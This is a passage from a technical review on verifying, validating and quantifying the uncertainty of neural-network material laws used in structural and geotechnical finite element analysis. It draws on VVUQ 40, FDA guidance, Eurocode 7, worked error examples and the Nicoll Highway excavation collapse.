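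Validation checks whether the equations represent reality well enough for the purpose, and it needs measurements that were not used to fit the model. Uncertainty quantification then estimates how far a prediction could be from the truth. For example, if the steel bar's Young's modulus is known only to within 2%, its stretch of 0.75 mm under 150 kN is uncertain by about 0.015 mm.

### What changes when the law is learned

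An engineer can check a routine for a hand-made law against the written equations, but a trained network has no equations apart from its own weights. The engineer can still check that a Fortran translation of the network gives the same stresses as the Python original, but has no formula for the stresses that the network should have learned. For most neural networks, no theory predicts how fast the error should fall as the data or the number of units grows. Jakeman and colleagues add that the error often levels off because training settles on a poor solution. Richardson extrapolation, which relies on the error falling at a regular rate, is therefore hard to apply.

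One substitute they propose is to treat a network with random weights as if it were the real material, generate data from it, and train a second network on those data. The second network could reproduce the first exactly, so any remaining error comes from the code, the training or the limited data. Another is to repeat the training with different samples and random starting points, and report how much the error varies. Keeping only the best of ten training runs, as Xu and colleagues did for their truss, does not show this variation.

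Most researchers verify a learned model only by measuring its error on test data held back from training. Jakeman and colleagues call this "insufficient", because a single test error does not show how the result would change with more data or a larger network. Validation means checking whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose. A test on held-back data does not do this either, because the data usually come from the same source as the training data and so measure accuracy only under familiar conditions.

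The data also need checking. Jakeman and colleagues want modellers to document noise, bias and how they handle missing results, which can arise when a simulation crashes. This could matter a good deal for a law trained on simulated microstructures. If the simulations tend to crash when the material is close to failure, and the researchers drop those runs, the network is not trained on the states that an engineer most needs it to predict.

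Learned models bring two further kinds of uncertainty. Sampling error comes from training on limited data, and optimisation error comes from training that stops before reaching the best possible weights. An engineer could estimate both by training 20 networks on different samples and running the structural analysis with each. If the force in a beam averaged 1,000 kN with a standard deviation of 60 kN, roughly one network in 20 would predict more than 1,100 kN. But all 20 networks would share any fault caused by a kind of loading the laboratory never tested, so the spread in their predictions would not reveal it.

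This last kind of error, in the form of the model itself, is the hardest to quantify. Jakeman and colleagues report some progress in quantifying it for hybrid models that embed a less reliable part in reliable equations. A finite element analysis with a learned material law is such a model, because equilibrium still holds when the law is wrong.

### Applying the recommendations to a soil law

Suppose a network has learned the behaviour of a soft clay from triaxial compression tests, and an engineer wants to use it for a deep excavation. Retaining walls will hold back the clay on both sides, and heavy horizontal beams called struts will keep the walls apart.

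The first recommendations concern the model's purpose. The engineer states which outputs matter, such as wall movement or strut force, and specifies the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and application. Here, verification might use a single element with a known answer, and calibration might use tests on clay from the site. Validation might use wall movements and strut forces measured at a finished excavation nearby. The application is the planned excavation, for which no measurements exist yet. At each stage, the problem becomes more complex and the data become scarcer.

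Listing the conditions shows that triaxial compression tests don't reproduce the loading below the excavation floor. There, digging removes weight from above while the walls squeeze the clay from the side, whereas the tests press hardest along the vertical axis. The network could fit every test and still have no basis for predicting how the clay below the floor will respond.

Jakeman and colleagues also distinguish training, which sets the weights, from calibration, which finds the inputs that make the trained model match a particular system. For the clay, these inputs might include the initial stress in the ground, if the network was designed to accept it.

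The error measure used in training should also suit the model's purpose. The mean squared error penalises a stress that is too high as much as one that is too low. In an excavation, a law that overestimates the clay's strength is more harmful, because it can lead to struts that are too weak, while one that underestimates it mainly wastes steel. Jakeman and colleagues suggest an asymmetric error measure for models that have to capture large events.

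They also recommend comparing a learned model with the best conventional alternative and counting all the resources it needs, including those for generating data and training. Researchers often neglect this. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of 76 machine-learning papers on the equations of fluid flow, in which 79% claimed to beat standard methods on the basis of weak comparisons. A fair comparison for the clay network is a good hand-made clay law, fitted with equal care to the same tests.

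### Evidence in proportion to risk

A 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation*, addresses how much evidence is enough for models used with medical devices. It is now called VVUQ 40, short for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. ASME summarises its principle as credibility in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on the model and to the consequences if the decision is wrong.

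The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on the standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A manufacturer first states the question, for instance whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. It then describes the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence will help answer the question. Next it assesses model risk, which combines model influence (the weight of the simulation relative to other evidence) with decision consequence (the harm that a wrong answer could cause).

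At the FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan stressed that the consequence depends only on the question, not on the model. A better network cannot make a fractured implant less harmful. But the manufacturer can reduce the model's influence by adding physical tests.

The risk then determines how rigorous each check should be. In the example from Pathmanathan (2024), the lowest level of laboratory validation uses one sample, the middle level uses several, and the highest uses enough for meaningful statistics. The manufacturer justifies the plan before doing the work, and afterwards judges whether the results support the intended use.

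### One soil law, two decisions

By the same logic, the demands on the clay network depend on whether an engineer uses it to compare early design options or to size the struts.

| | Comparing early options | Sizing the struts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which layout moves the ground least? | What force must each strut resist? |
| Model influence | Moderate, because a full design follows | High, if no other method supplies the forces |
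| Consequence of a wrong decision | Wasted design time | Possible collapse and deaths |
| Main evidence | A stable ranking of the options | Accurate forces, checked against measurements |

For the early comparison, only the order of the options matters. If the true wall movements are 40 mm for one layout and 60 mm for another, a network that overstates both by 20% predicts 48 and 72 mm, which leaves the order unchanged. The engineer could retrain the network a few times to see whether the order changes, and repeat one or two of the analyses with a hand-made law. The engineer should take more care if one layout relies much more than the others on the clay below the excavation floor, because the network's errors may then differ between layouts.

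A network used to design the struts needs stronger evidence than one used to rank layouts. If a strut fails, its load passes to its neighbours, and the whole excavation can collapse, as happened beside Singapore's Nicoll Highway in 2004. A network that understates the strut force by 20% predicts 1,000 kN where the true force is 1,250 kN, and it can do so even if it ranks the layouts correctly. The evidence should include tests on clay from every important layer, with loading paths like those below the excavation floor, and a comparison with strut forces measured at a similar excavation. The engineer should also set the acceptable error in advance.

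The engineer can reduce the network's influence by running a second analysis with a hand-made law to get independent strut forces. The site team can also use load cells on the struts to detect a problem during digging, while there is still time to add support. If gathering the evidence would cost more than the network saves, the engineer may instead use a hand-made law for the struts from the start.

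The argument above applies VVUQ 40 by analogy, because the standard covers physics-based models of medical devices. It also does not prescribe the tests or the rigour for a given application. FDA's own guidance excludes machine learning, and for a hybrid model it covers only the parts based on physical principles. There are closer precedents for AI models. FDA's guidance on AI in drug submissions uses the same combination of influence and consequence, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Credibility Assessment of Computational Models*, Behandish, Stinville and colleagues propose a similar process for AI models that predict fatigue and creep in metal alloys.

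For hybrid models, Pathmanathan recommended separating the physics-based and data-driven parts as far as possible and assessing each with its own methods. A learned material law is easy to separate because the solver calls it as a separate routine. But in the truss experiment, networks that predicted individual stresses well became unstable inside the solver, so the engineer has to test the combination too.

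### Standards for learned models

ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, has not published a standard. The portfolio that ASME issued in March 2026 covers subjects ranging from solid mechanics to medical devices but includes no standard on machine learning. The closest item is VVUQ 60.1, a guideline for choosing simulation software, whether based on theory or on empirical data. The subcommittee met in May at ASME's symposium, and the programme announced the release of a guide to the life cycle of models but no machine-learning standard (ASME, 2026). In early December 2026, ASME's web page *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, which is partly out of date, still listed no machine-learning standard as published or forthcoming.

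The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has described its work on a framework for judging learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (Kaizer, 2025). He asks why such models should be treated differently, given that engineers have fitted models to data for over a century. He proposes treating a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which the modeller knows more than the data reveal. Under such a framework, a hand-made clay law and a learned one would have to meet the same conditions.

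SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes methods for checking AI in vehicles but sets no mandatory requirements. A draft specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC covers checking AI systems of all kinds. Neither document is specific to engineering simulation.

### What design codes require

European engineers design foundations and excavations under Eurocode 7. The first generation of this code gave little guidance on numerical models. Pruška's *Second Generation of Eurocode 7 and Approach to Partial Factors* describes the recommendations in the second, which applies in practice from October 2027. Designers should choose a material model that suits the material, its stress state and the required accuracy. They should also carry out a sensitivity analysis and check the model's reliability. Their report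 should explain the model's assumptions and limitations, how they derived its parameters and verified the model, and whether the results are plausible.

Moormann explains in *Second Generation of Eurocode 7* that engineers using the new code also grade projects by risk, placing each in a geotechnical category according to the consequence of failure and the complexity of the ground.

Safety against collapse comes mainly from partial factors, which make loads larger or strengths smaller than their expected values. Designers using numerical models normally make two checks and use the less favourable result, as Burlon sets out in *2nde Generation of Eurocode 7*. In the first, they divide the soil's strength by a factor of 1.25 for friction and cohesion, or 1.4 for the short-term strength of clay. In the second, they leave the soil's strength unchanged and multiply the computed structural forces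 by 1.35. Countries may change these values, and the code adjusts them for the consequences of failure. If the unfactored analysis gives a strut force of 1,000 kN, the second check requires the strut to resist 1,350 kN. If the analysis with weakened soil gives 1,450 kN, the strut must resist that larger force.

The second check works with any material law, but the first is awkward for a black-box network, which has no strength parameter to reduce. Dividing all the network's stresses by 1.25 would leave the friction of sand unchanged, because friction depends on the ratio of shear stress to normal stress. In clay, it would reduce the strength but also the stiffness, which Burlon says designers should not factor. A network could instead take the soil's strength as an input, if its training data covered a range of strengths, or the engineer could make the first check with a hand-made law. The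 factors can also be difficult to apply to advanced hand-made laws, for which Pruška notes that the code gives no specific instructions.

Neither Burlon nor Pruška discusses learned material laws. Burlon expects AI to suggest ground parameters and first drafts of designs, with the designer still responsible for the values chosen. In steel design, *EN 1993-1-14:2025* (2025) sets principles and requirements for advanced finite element models, including how to assess safety. An engineer using a learned soil law under Eurocode 7 would have to justify it under the general rules for numerical models. Those rules require the engineer to show how the parameters were derived, which is harder to review for a network because even an experienced engineer cannot judge a single weight the way they can see that a friction angle of 50° is implausible for soft clay.

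### When process becomes paperwork

The sixteen recommendations and the nine-step assessment can easily turn into paperwork, because an engineer could complete every heading of a credibility report without running any test that might show the law to be wrong. The standard of acceptance is also subjective, according to Jakeman and colleagues, and an FDA panellist at the webinar described the final judgement as "a justification exercise" that is sometimes "somewhat subjective". Kaizer argues that most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgement and may therefore miss kinds of error that nobody has met before.

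Jakeman and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say they want to guide modellers "rather than creating a rigid checklist". They concede that the documentation may seem burdensome, but argue that it makes a model more trustworthy and easier for others to adopt. They also cite evidence that informal reporting hides problems. In the survey of fluid-flow research, 94.8% of 232 abstracts reported only positive results. Grading by risk also reduces the burden, since the early comparison of layouts might need only a page of notes.

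This reply is convincing only if the plan includes a test that the law could fail. For the struts, the engineer could write down the largest acceptable error, then predict the forces at a finished excavation before seeing the measurements. If the prediction missed by more than that error, the law would be unfit for sizing struts, even if its documentation were complete.

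## Whether a small material error stays small in a structure

Researchers usually measure a learned law's error in the stress at single material points, but engineers design with quantities such as the force in a strut or the movement of a wall. The equilibrium calculation that links the two can reduce the error or amplify it.

### From a wrong stress to a wrong displacement

Suppose the steel bar hardens slightly after yielding at 200 MPa, with a slope of 2 GPa. Under a load of 210 kN, equilibrium fixes its stress at 210 MPa whatever the material law, and the correct strain is 0.006. If a learned law predicts stresses 2 MPa too low once the bar yields, an error of 1%, the solver stretches the bar until the predicted stress reaches 210 MPa. This happens at a strain of 0.007, so the 1% error in stress causes a 17% error in the bar's extension.

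The strain error is roughly the stress error divided by the tangent stiffness. In the elastic range, where the tangent stiffness is 200 GPa, the same 2 MPa error would change the strain by only 0.00001. The error also stays small if the engineer prescribes the extension instead of the load, because the strain is then correct and only the stress is 1% too low.

The wrong strain becomes part of the network's next input. If the training data for the bar ended at a strain of 0.0065, the true strain would stay within the training range but the simulated strain would end outside it. Errors there can be far larger. *CANN-EUCLID* recovered one law for a fibre-reinforced material almost exactly, with a median error below 0.02% of the typical stress even outside the training range. However, the largest error there was 4,400 times the typical stress, because the law contains an exponential term that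 magnifies a tiny error in a coefficient at large strains.

Most structures can also carry a load along more than one path, and a material error then shifts load between the paths. For example, if two identical elastic bars are clamped side by side between rigid plates that cannot tilt and share a load of 300 kN, each carries 150 kN. If a learned law makes one bar 10% too stiff, the computed forces are 157 and 143 kN. The error in each force is only about 5%, but an engineer who sized the second bar for 143 kN would make it too weak. A check of the total load would not detect the error, because the two forces still add up to 300 kN.

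*CANN-EUCLID* provides good evidence that errors in a material law can have little effect on the stresses predicted in a structure. Its networks learned twelve hand-made elastic laws from a simulated test on a plate with a hole. The researchers then measured the stress errors over evenly sampled deformations beyond the training range, and in a finite element simulation of a different plate, with elliptical holes, stretched to twice its height. For the two isotropic laws that the networks learned least well, the median errors were 29% and 26% of the typical stress over the sampled deformations, but 0.6% and 0.8% in the plate. The researchers explain that an elastic body settles where its stored energy is lowest, so it seldom reaches the extreme deformations in the sample.

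The plate was a favourable case, since the simulation prescribed its stretch and not the load. The median errors also don't reflect the large local ones. For four of the six laws with a preferred direction, the largest error in the plate was between 2.6 and 24 times the typical stress. An engineer checking for fracture needs the stress at the worst point, and a low median error is little evidence that this stress is accurate.

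A simulation can predict displacements accurately and still get the stresses wrong. *Automatic-Differentiation-Enabled Finite Element Model Updating* (2026) compares constitutive networks trained on different tests of rubber-like materials. The choice of test affected the stress error about ten times as much as the displacement error, because the geometry and the prescribed boundary displacements largely determine how the body deforms. A close match with measured displacements is therefore weak evidence that the material law is correct.

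Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, found a similar gap in networks that predict the displacements of a whole elastic solid with cavities. Of the networks tested in three dimensions, the one with the lowest displacement error had one of the highest stress errors, 5.3 times that of another network. Stress depends on differences between neighbouring displacements, and a displacement error gives little weight to the short, stiff patterns of deformation that dominate those differences.

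### A false dip in a ten-element bar

In the examples so far, the learned stress rises with strain. If the stress-strain curve has a small dip, the equilibrium equations may have several solutions.

As an example, a steel bar 1 m long is divided into ten equal elements. The steel is elastic up to 250 MPa, at a strain of 0.00125, and then hardens slightly to 260 MPa at a strain of 0.00225. A network has learned an elastic curve that rises correctly to 250 MPa with a slope of 200 GPa, but then falls to 240 MPa over the strain range in which the steel hardens. The network's stress is at most 8% too low, but its slope after the peak is −10 GPa instead of +10 GPa.

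Every element must carry the same stress, since the force is the same all along the bar. At 240 MPa, however, the learned curve allows two strains, 0.0012 on the way up and 0.00225 at the bottom of the dip. One element can reach 0.00225 while the other nine shorten to 0.0012. The average strain is then

(0.00225 + 9 × 0.0012) / 10 = 0.001305,

so the bar has stretched by 1.305 mm. In the true material all ten elements would have that strain, and the stress would be 250.6 MPa. The simulation instead concentrates the deformation in a tenth of the bar, and nothing in the material determines which tenth. Rounding errors may decide it.

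A finer mesh, which normally improves a finite element solution, makes this one worse.

| Number of elements | Average strain at 240 MPa, one element in the dip | Change from the peak (0.00125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002250 | +0.001000 |
| 10 | 0.001305 | +0.000055 |
| 21 | 0.001250 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.001211 | −0.000039 |

With 100 elements, the bar is shorter at the bottom of the dip than at the peak, because the 99 unloading elements together shorten by more than the single element stretches. If the engineer pulls the end of the bar steadily outwards, the solver cannot follow this path, since the end would have to move back. The solver may jump to a distant solution or fail to converge. With ten elements, it can follow the path smoothly and produce a plausible curve in which the bar appears to soften after 250 MPa.

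*Data-Driven Games in Computational Mechanics* (2023) shows that a solution exists if the material law is coercive, which roughly means that the material always strongly resists large strains, and if the structure has no mechanism that lets it move without straining. The solution is unique if the law is also strictly monotone, so that any change in strain produces a change in stress that opposes it. Neither condition requires the law to conserve energy. The elastic sheet's law produces energy but is strictly monotone, so it gives a unique answer under a steady load. The dipping curve conserves energy but is not strictly monotone, and its answer is not unique.

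Real softening materials such as concrete cause the same dependence on the mesh. Engineers correct for it by adjusting the softening curve to the element size, so that a crack absorbs the right amount of energy on any mesh. This correction cannot be used for a false dip, because there is no right amount of energy to match.

### Accumulation over a loading history

If a material remembers its past, the errors of one increment carry over into the next. *Constitutive parameterized deep energy method for solid mechanics problems* (2026) analyses this for networks that compute the deformation of a body increment by increment. In its simplest form, the argument is that the error eₙ after n increments obeys

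eₙ₊₁ ≤ L eₙ + ζ,

where ζ is the new error in each increment and L describes how strongly the result depends on the state before it.

For an elastic structure, L is zero because earlier states do not matter. If L is 0.9, the total error cannot exceed ten times the error of a single increment. If L is 1, it can reach 100 times that error after 100 increments, and if L is 1.05, about 2,600 times. These are upper limits, and errors of opposite sign may cancel. L depends on the structure and its loading as well as on the network, so the same ζ can be harmless in one structure and cause serious errors in another.

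Measured errors often accumulate less severely. *Machine Learning-Accelerated Time Integration of Plasticity Models* (2026) uses a network to update the plastic strain of a metal under cyclic loading, with stresses of up to about 900 MPa. Over 10 cycles with five increments per half-cycle, the largest stress error was 4.8 MPa. Over 100 cycles it was 49.3 MPa, or 5% of the highest stress. Accumulation may not explain the whole increase, because a longer run has more chances to produce a large error. Most errors at the cycle peaks stayed below 10 MPa.

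A network can also avoid passing on its own stress errors, as the whole-path network in *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* does. When the researchers lengthened the history in ten stages, the relative error stayed between 0.33% and 1.06% with no upward trend. However, they supplied correct strains throughout. In a solver, the strains come from earlier stresses, so the recorded history would contain errors.

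Accumulated errors also vary across a structure. In the steel plate simulated by Yatkın and colleagues, the histories at three integration points had 7,800, 16,000 and 23,000 increments. A network whose predictions drift with the number of steps would be wrong by a different amount at each point, and the stiffer regions would then carry extra load for no physical reason. Where a learned law determines when elements are deleted, as in this plate, the load shifts abruptly, because an error in the damage has no effect until an element is deleted and its neighbours take over its load.

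### Energy growth in dynamic runs

In a dynamic simulation, a material law that releases energy over a closed cycle can make a vibration grow. Suppose a round mast sways equally easily in two perpendicular directions, and a learned law adds a false coupling between them. Displacement in each direction then produces a force in the other equal to 2% of the restoring force, with opposite signs for the two directions. If the top of the mast circles in one particular direction, this force pushes it forward along its path. Without damping, the amplitude grows by 6.5% per cycle and doubles in 11 cycles.

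The coupling acts like a damping ratio of −1%, where 100% is the least damping that prevents the mast from oscillating. If the true damping ratio is 0.5%, the computed sway grows without limit and the engineer will notice. If it is 2%, the circular sway dies away at half the correct rate but looks normal.

A material law can create energy on some cycles without causing runaway growth. The elastic sheet's law would not cause such growth in free vibration with equal masses in the two directions. The sheet's strong cross-stiffness gives its two natural vibrations different frequencies, so the strain path keeps changing direction and the sheet alternately gains and loses energy. It gains energy steadily only if an outside force repeatedly drives it round the same loop.

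*A robust and stable hybrid neural network/finite element method for 2D flows* (2026) describes a slower kind of failure in fluid flow. The network's errors gradually shifted the flow outside the conditions covered by its training data, and the network then produced a large error at every step. The errors did not disrupt the solver's convergence or grow explosively. Networks with a lower validation error sometimes made the drift worse, because they were more sensitive to the quality of their inputs. Incremental material laws also feed their outputs back as inputs, so solids may behave similarly, but this evidence comes only from fluids.

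### Runs that stop and runs that finish

An implicit program that cannot reach equilibrium usually tries a smaller increment, and stops when the increment becomes too small. A visible failure like this delays the work but does not put a wrong number into the design. The unconstrained networks in the truss experiment mostly failed visibly, as does a law without the growth term that stops an element from being crushed flat. *A Neural-Network Framework to Learn History-Dependent Constitutive Laws* describes an alternative to that term, which is to add artificial training data from a model that stiffens properly.

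Trying to repair a failed run can do more harm than the failure. An engineer who loosens the convergence tolerance or adds artificial damping may get the 100-element bar past its jump and obtain a complete load-displacement curve that describes no real material.

A run that finishes shows only that the learned stresses balance the loads. The steel plate simulation completed even though the predicted damage decreased in places. Explicit programs give even less warning, because they have no iterations that could fail to converge. Plausible wrong answers are therefore more dangerous than failed runs, and they can also occur without a neural network.

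### The Nicoll Highway collapse

On 20 April 2004, an 80 m length of an excavation beside the Nicoll Highway in Singapore collapsed and killed four workers. The contractor was building a tunnel for the underground Circle Line in about 30 m of soft marine clay. The excavation was about 30 m deep. Concrete walls 20 m apart held back the ground, with nine levels of steel struts in place between them.

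The designers had used PLAXIS, a finite element program for soil, with the Mohr-Coulomb law, a standard hand-made law in which strength grows with the pressure between the soil grains. The program offered two ways to represent clay that cannot drain. In Method B, the engineer enters the clay's undrained strength directly. The designers chose Method A, in which the program calculates the strength from the friction between the grains. The manual recommended Method A, according to Endicott (2013) in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*.

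Ng (2021) explains in *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse* why the Mohr-Coulomb law in this setting predicts too much strength for soft clay. When the clay shears without draining, its water pressure rises and the grains carry less of the load. The law instead keeps the average pressure between the grains constant. If that pressure actually falls by 15% before the clay fails, the law overestimates the strength by about 18%.

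Endicott estimates that the error in soil strength reduced the computed force on the wall by only about 4% in any one stage of digging. The force changes proportionally less than the strength because most of it comes from the weight of the soil. At a depth of 20 m, in clay weighing 18 kN per cubic metre with a strength of 30 kPa, the pressure on a wall that yields to the soil is 18 × 20 − 2 × 30 = 300 kPa. With 18% more strength, the pressure is 289 kPa, just under 4% less.

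Yet the computed wall displacement was about half of what Method B gives, and Endicott says the bending moment was too low by a similar amount. He attributes this to accumulation over the stages. Ten successive reductions of 4% would compound to a reduction of only about a third, so yielding of the clay probably also contributed. Below the excavation floor, the net pressure on the wall is the push from outside minus the resistance from inside. For an excavation 9 m deep in the same clay, it is 18 × 9 − 4 × 30 = 42 kPa. The 18% error in strength reduces it to 20 kPa, less than half.

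Tunnels and Tunnelling reports a much larger error in strength, from a lecture by Richard Davies, a consultant who investigated the collapse for Singapore's Land Transport Authority. He put the overestimate of strength at some 50% and said that the analysis underestimated bending moments by a factor of two. His figure for strength and Endicott's probably have different baselines. Endicott's applies to clay that has fully settled under the weight above it. Davies relied on cone tests in the ground, and he thought the lower clay had probably not finished settling under the fill placed on it decades earlier. Its grains would then have carried less pressure from the start, making its true strength lower. Neither account discusses the difference. Ng also gives a figure of 50%, but for the underestimate of bending moments and deflections, on which all three accounts roughly agree.

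The analysis ran to completion and gave believable results. About three months before the collapse, a university professor pointed out the error at two other places on the project. The designers defended Method A with a mistaken reading of measured wall movements, and senior managers took no action. When the walls moved further than predicted, the engineers twice adjusted the soil strengths in the model until it matched the largest displacement, and relaxed the alarm limit. According to Endicott, the adjusted model matched neither the curvature of the wall nor the forces in the struts. Measured strut forces were falling when the model predicted they would rise. The alarms were set to detect only excessive force, so they did not go off when a strut was carrying 35% of its design load.

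The collapse began at the steel connections between the struts and the walers, the horizontal beams that spread the struts' force along the wall. After some stiffening plates there buckled, the contractor replaced them with channel sections. Tests later showed that the connection had about half the capacity it needed, and it lost strength suddenly once it yielded. On the morning of the collapse, connections at the ninth level buckled and load passed to the eighth. Davies said that the eighth-level struts had 50% more capacity and held until about three in the afternoon. When they failed, the remaining levels could not carry the load.

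The public inquiry named four major causes: the design of the connection, the two faulty back-analyses, inadequate monitoring and the incorrect use of the program. It also listed fifteen contributory causes, including the lack of an independent design review and the decision to keep working despite warnings.

Engineers still disagree about how much the material error mattered. Davies argued that with the correct clay strength and the usual safety factors, the design could have survived the failure of a ninth-level connection. The walls were 0.8 m thick, compared with 1.5 m in the replacement station. David Hight, an expert for the contractor, disputed that the design errors made the collapse inevitable. He noted that the strut loads had not risen after digging passed the ninth level, and proposed that vertical movement between the walls and the posts supporting the struts forced the connections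 to fail. Endicott adds that the wall had formed only one of the two hinges it needed to fail. Most plausibly, the material error removed the reserve that might have contained a connection failure.

*Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* (2010) shows that a better soil law was possible. It uses MIT-E3, an advanced hand-made law, and reproduces the measured wall deflections and strut loads reasonably well. The law's parameters came directly from high-quality laboratory tests that became available only after the inquiry.

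### What error bounds assume

An error bound is a proof that the error in a computed solution cannot exceed some limit. For an elastic structure at small strain, a short argument gives one. Let ε be the true strains and ε̂ those computed with the learned law σ̂, under the same loads and supports. Both stress fields balance the same loads, so their difference does no work on the difference in strain:

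∫ (σ̂(ε̂) − σ(ε)) · (ε̂ − ε) dV = 0.

If the slope of the learned law is at least m in every direction, and m is positive, it follows that

‖ε̂ − ε‖ ≤ ‖σ̂(ε) − σ(ε)‖ / m,

where the double bars mean the root mean square over the volume. The hardening bar reaches this limit exactly, since 2 MPa divided by 2 GPa is 0.001. For the bar with the false dip, m is −10 GPa and the argument fails. Even where it holds, the limit applies to an average over the structure, so the strain at the edge of a hole may be much further from the truth.

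Shaffer, Kinch and colleagues (2026), in *A meshfree exterior calculus for generalizable and data-efficient learning of physics*, prove a bound that also includes the error of the numerical grid. They combine a learned local law with a solver that works on scattered points, and show that

solution error ≤ C (A h + B γ),

where h is the point spacing and γ is the largest error of the learned law anywhere in its training range. The constants A and B depend on the numerical method. C measures the stability of the problem, and the proof requires the learned law to respond weakly to changes compared with a fixed stabilising term. As the law approaches that limit, C grows without bound.

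The bound explains why a local law can transfer to new shapes, since the shape affects the bound only through its constants. In tests on linear elasticity, a local law trained on 100 plates with a single hole had an error of 2.9% on similar plates and 2.7% on plates with several holes. Networks that predict the whole solution directly had errors of 13% to 32% on the plates with several holes. The theory covers only steady problems whose inputs stay inside the training range. It also requires the law's largest error, which a finite test set can miss.

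An engineer would therefore like a bound on the law itself. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Constitutive Relations from Indirect Observations Using Deep Neural Networks*, derive one for a one-dimensional problem with a stiffness that varies along its length. The network learns this stiffness from measured displacements and loads. Its error is at most proportional to

(training error + h²) / γ,

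where h is the element size and γ here measures how much the training displacements differ from one another. If all the tests deform the body in the same pattern, γ is zero and the bound is useless, however small the training error. Once the training error dominates, a finer mesh does not help. The result assumes a smooth stiffness and a network able to represent it, and it does not cover a stiffness that changes with strain.

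Other bounds take the material law as given. *Energy-Based Error Bound of Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions in Elasticity* (Guo and Haghighat, 2022) starts from a displacement field that satisfies the supports and a separate stress field that balances the loads. The two fields are exact only if the material law connects them at every point, and the energy of the mismatch bounds the error of both. For the elastic bar, the mismatch energy per unit volume is (σ − Eε)² / 2E. If the stress is 150 MPa and the computed strain is 0.0007, this is 250 J per cubic metre, which equals the energy of the strain error of 0.00005.

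The method requires a convex energy, and its bound is only approximate for fields computed by neural networks, because these satisfy the support conditions and the equilibrium equations only approximately. With a learned material law, the bound measures how accurately the solver has solved the problem defined by that law, and does not include the error in the law itself. Suppose the network has learned a modulus of 206 GPa for the bar, 3% too high. A strain of 0.000728 then fits the stress of 150 MPa exactly and the mismatch is zero, although the true strain is 0.00075.

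Error bounds become weaker as the material becomes more complicated. The estimates in *Constitutive parameterized deep energy method for solid mechanics problems* hold globally for linear elasticity, but only near a stable solution for large strains and plasticity. *Learning Memory and Material Dependent Constitutive Laws* (2025) proves that a network with memory can approximate the average behaviour of a one-dimensional viscoelastic composite as closely as desired, but the constants in its error estimate grow with the simulated time. None of these results covers a learned soil law with memory in an excavation that yields over ten stages of digging.

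## Whether obeying physical laws makes a prediction correct

Error bounds start from a small error in the material law, and supporters of physics-based networks expect built-in laws to keep that error small even on loading paths that nobody has tested. This claim goes further than thermodynamic consistency, because a consistent law can still describe the wrong material. For the steel bar, one line is enough to write such a law:

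ψ = ½ × 100 GPa × ε².

This law conserves energy on every path, gives zero stress at zero strain and is stable. It also has half the stiffness of steel, so it predicts that the bar stretches by 1.5 mm under 150 kN instead of 0.75 mm. The predicted strength can also be wrong without violating physical laws. If a law has a yield stress of 400 MPa instead of 200 MPa, the dissipation during yielding is 400 MPa times the size of the plastic strain rate, so it is never negative. An engineer who trusted this law would expect the bar to carry 400 kN, twice its real capacity.

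Even a material with ψ = 0, which has no stress, breaks neither law of thermodynamics. Networks that learn from displacements alone can arrive at this answer. Han and colleagues point out that zero stress everywhere satisfies equilibrium inside a weightless body at rest. Other researchers avoid the problem by adding measured boundary forces to the training data. Han and colleagues use a moving body, whose stresses must account for its accelerations.

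### A perforated sheet and a stretch of 3.5

*Automatic-Differentiation-Enabled Finite Element Model Updating* shows how wrong a network that obeys physical laws can be just outside its data. The researchers placed a constitutive network inside a finite element program and adjusted its weights until the computed displacements and forces matched measurements on a perforated polymer sheet. They compared the eight-term network that Linka and Kuhl introduced to a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 12 units. Both take the invariants I₁ and I₂ as inputs, derive the stress from a free energy and are polyconvex (a condition on the energy that supports stability at large strain).

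The data also included a second sheet with a different pattern of holes and two simple tests, uniaxial tension and pure shear. In the pure shear test, a wide strip stretches while its width stays constant. The researchers trained each network on three different selections of these data and tested it on all four experiments. The errors below are relative errors in stress for the two simple tests and in total force for the two sheets.

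| Training data | Network | Uniaxial tension | Pure shear | First sheet | Second sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sheet | Eight-term | 1,700% | 22% | 0.54% | 9.5% |
| First sheet | Fully connected | 39% | 12% | 0.54% | 8.4% |
| Tension and shear | Eight-term | 2.0% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Tension and shear | Fully connected | 1.5% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| Tension only | Eight-term | 1.4% | 36% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
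| Tension only | Fully connected | 0.6% | 41% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

After training on the first sheet, both networks reproduced its force with an error of about 0.5%, but the eight-term network's error in uniaxial tension reached 1,700%. The tension test stretched the polymer to 3.5 times its original length. In the sheet, the largest stretch was about 3.2, at the edges of the holes, and almost no stretches exceeded 3. Both networks followed the tension curve well up to a stretch of about 2.5 and then deviated from it.

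The researchers attribute the huge error to the exponential terms in the eight-term network. One has the form exp[w(I₁ − 3)²]. In uniaxial tension, I₁ − 3 is 6.7 at a stretch of 3 and 9.8 at a stretch of 3.5. With w = 0.1, for example, the term's contribution to the stress grows more than 300 times between these stretches. If the term supplies 1% of the stress at a stretch of 3, where it is hard to detect in the training data, its contribution at 3.5 is more than three times the total stress at 3.

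The fully connected network is more flexible within the data, but its energy cannot grow like this outside them. Its units use the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which approaches a straight line as x becomes large. Far outside the data, the energy therefore grows only in proportion to the invariants, as in the hand-made Mooney-Rivlin law. The network's error of 39% is still far too large for design.

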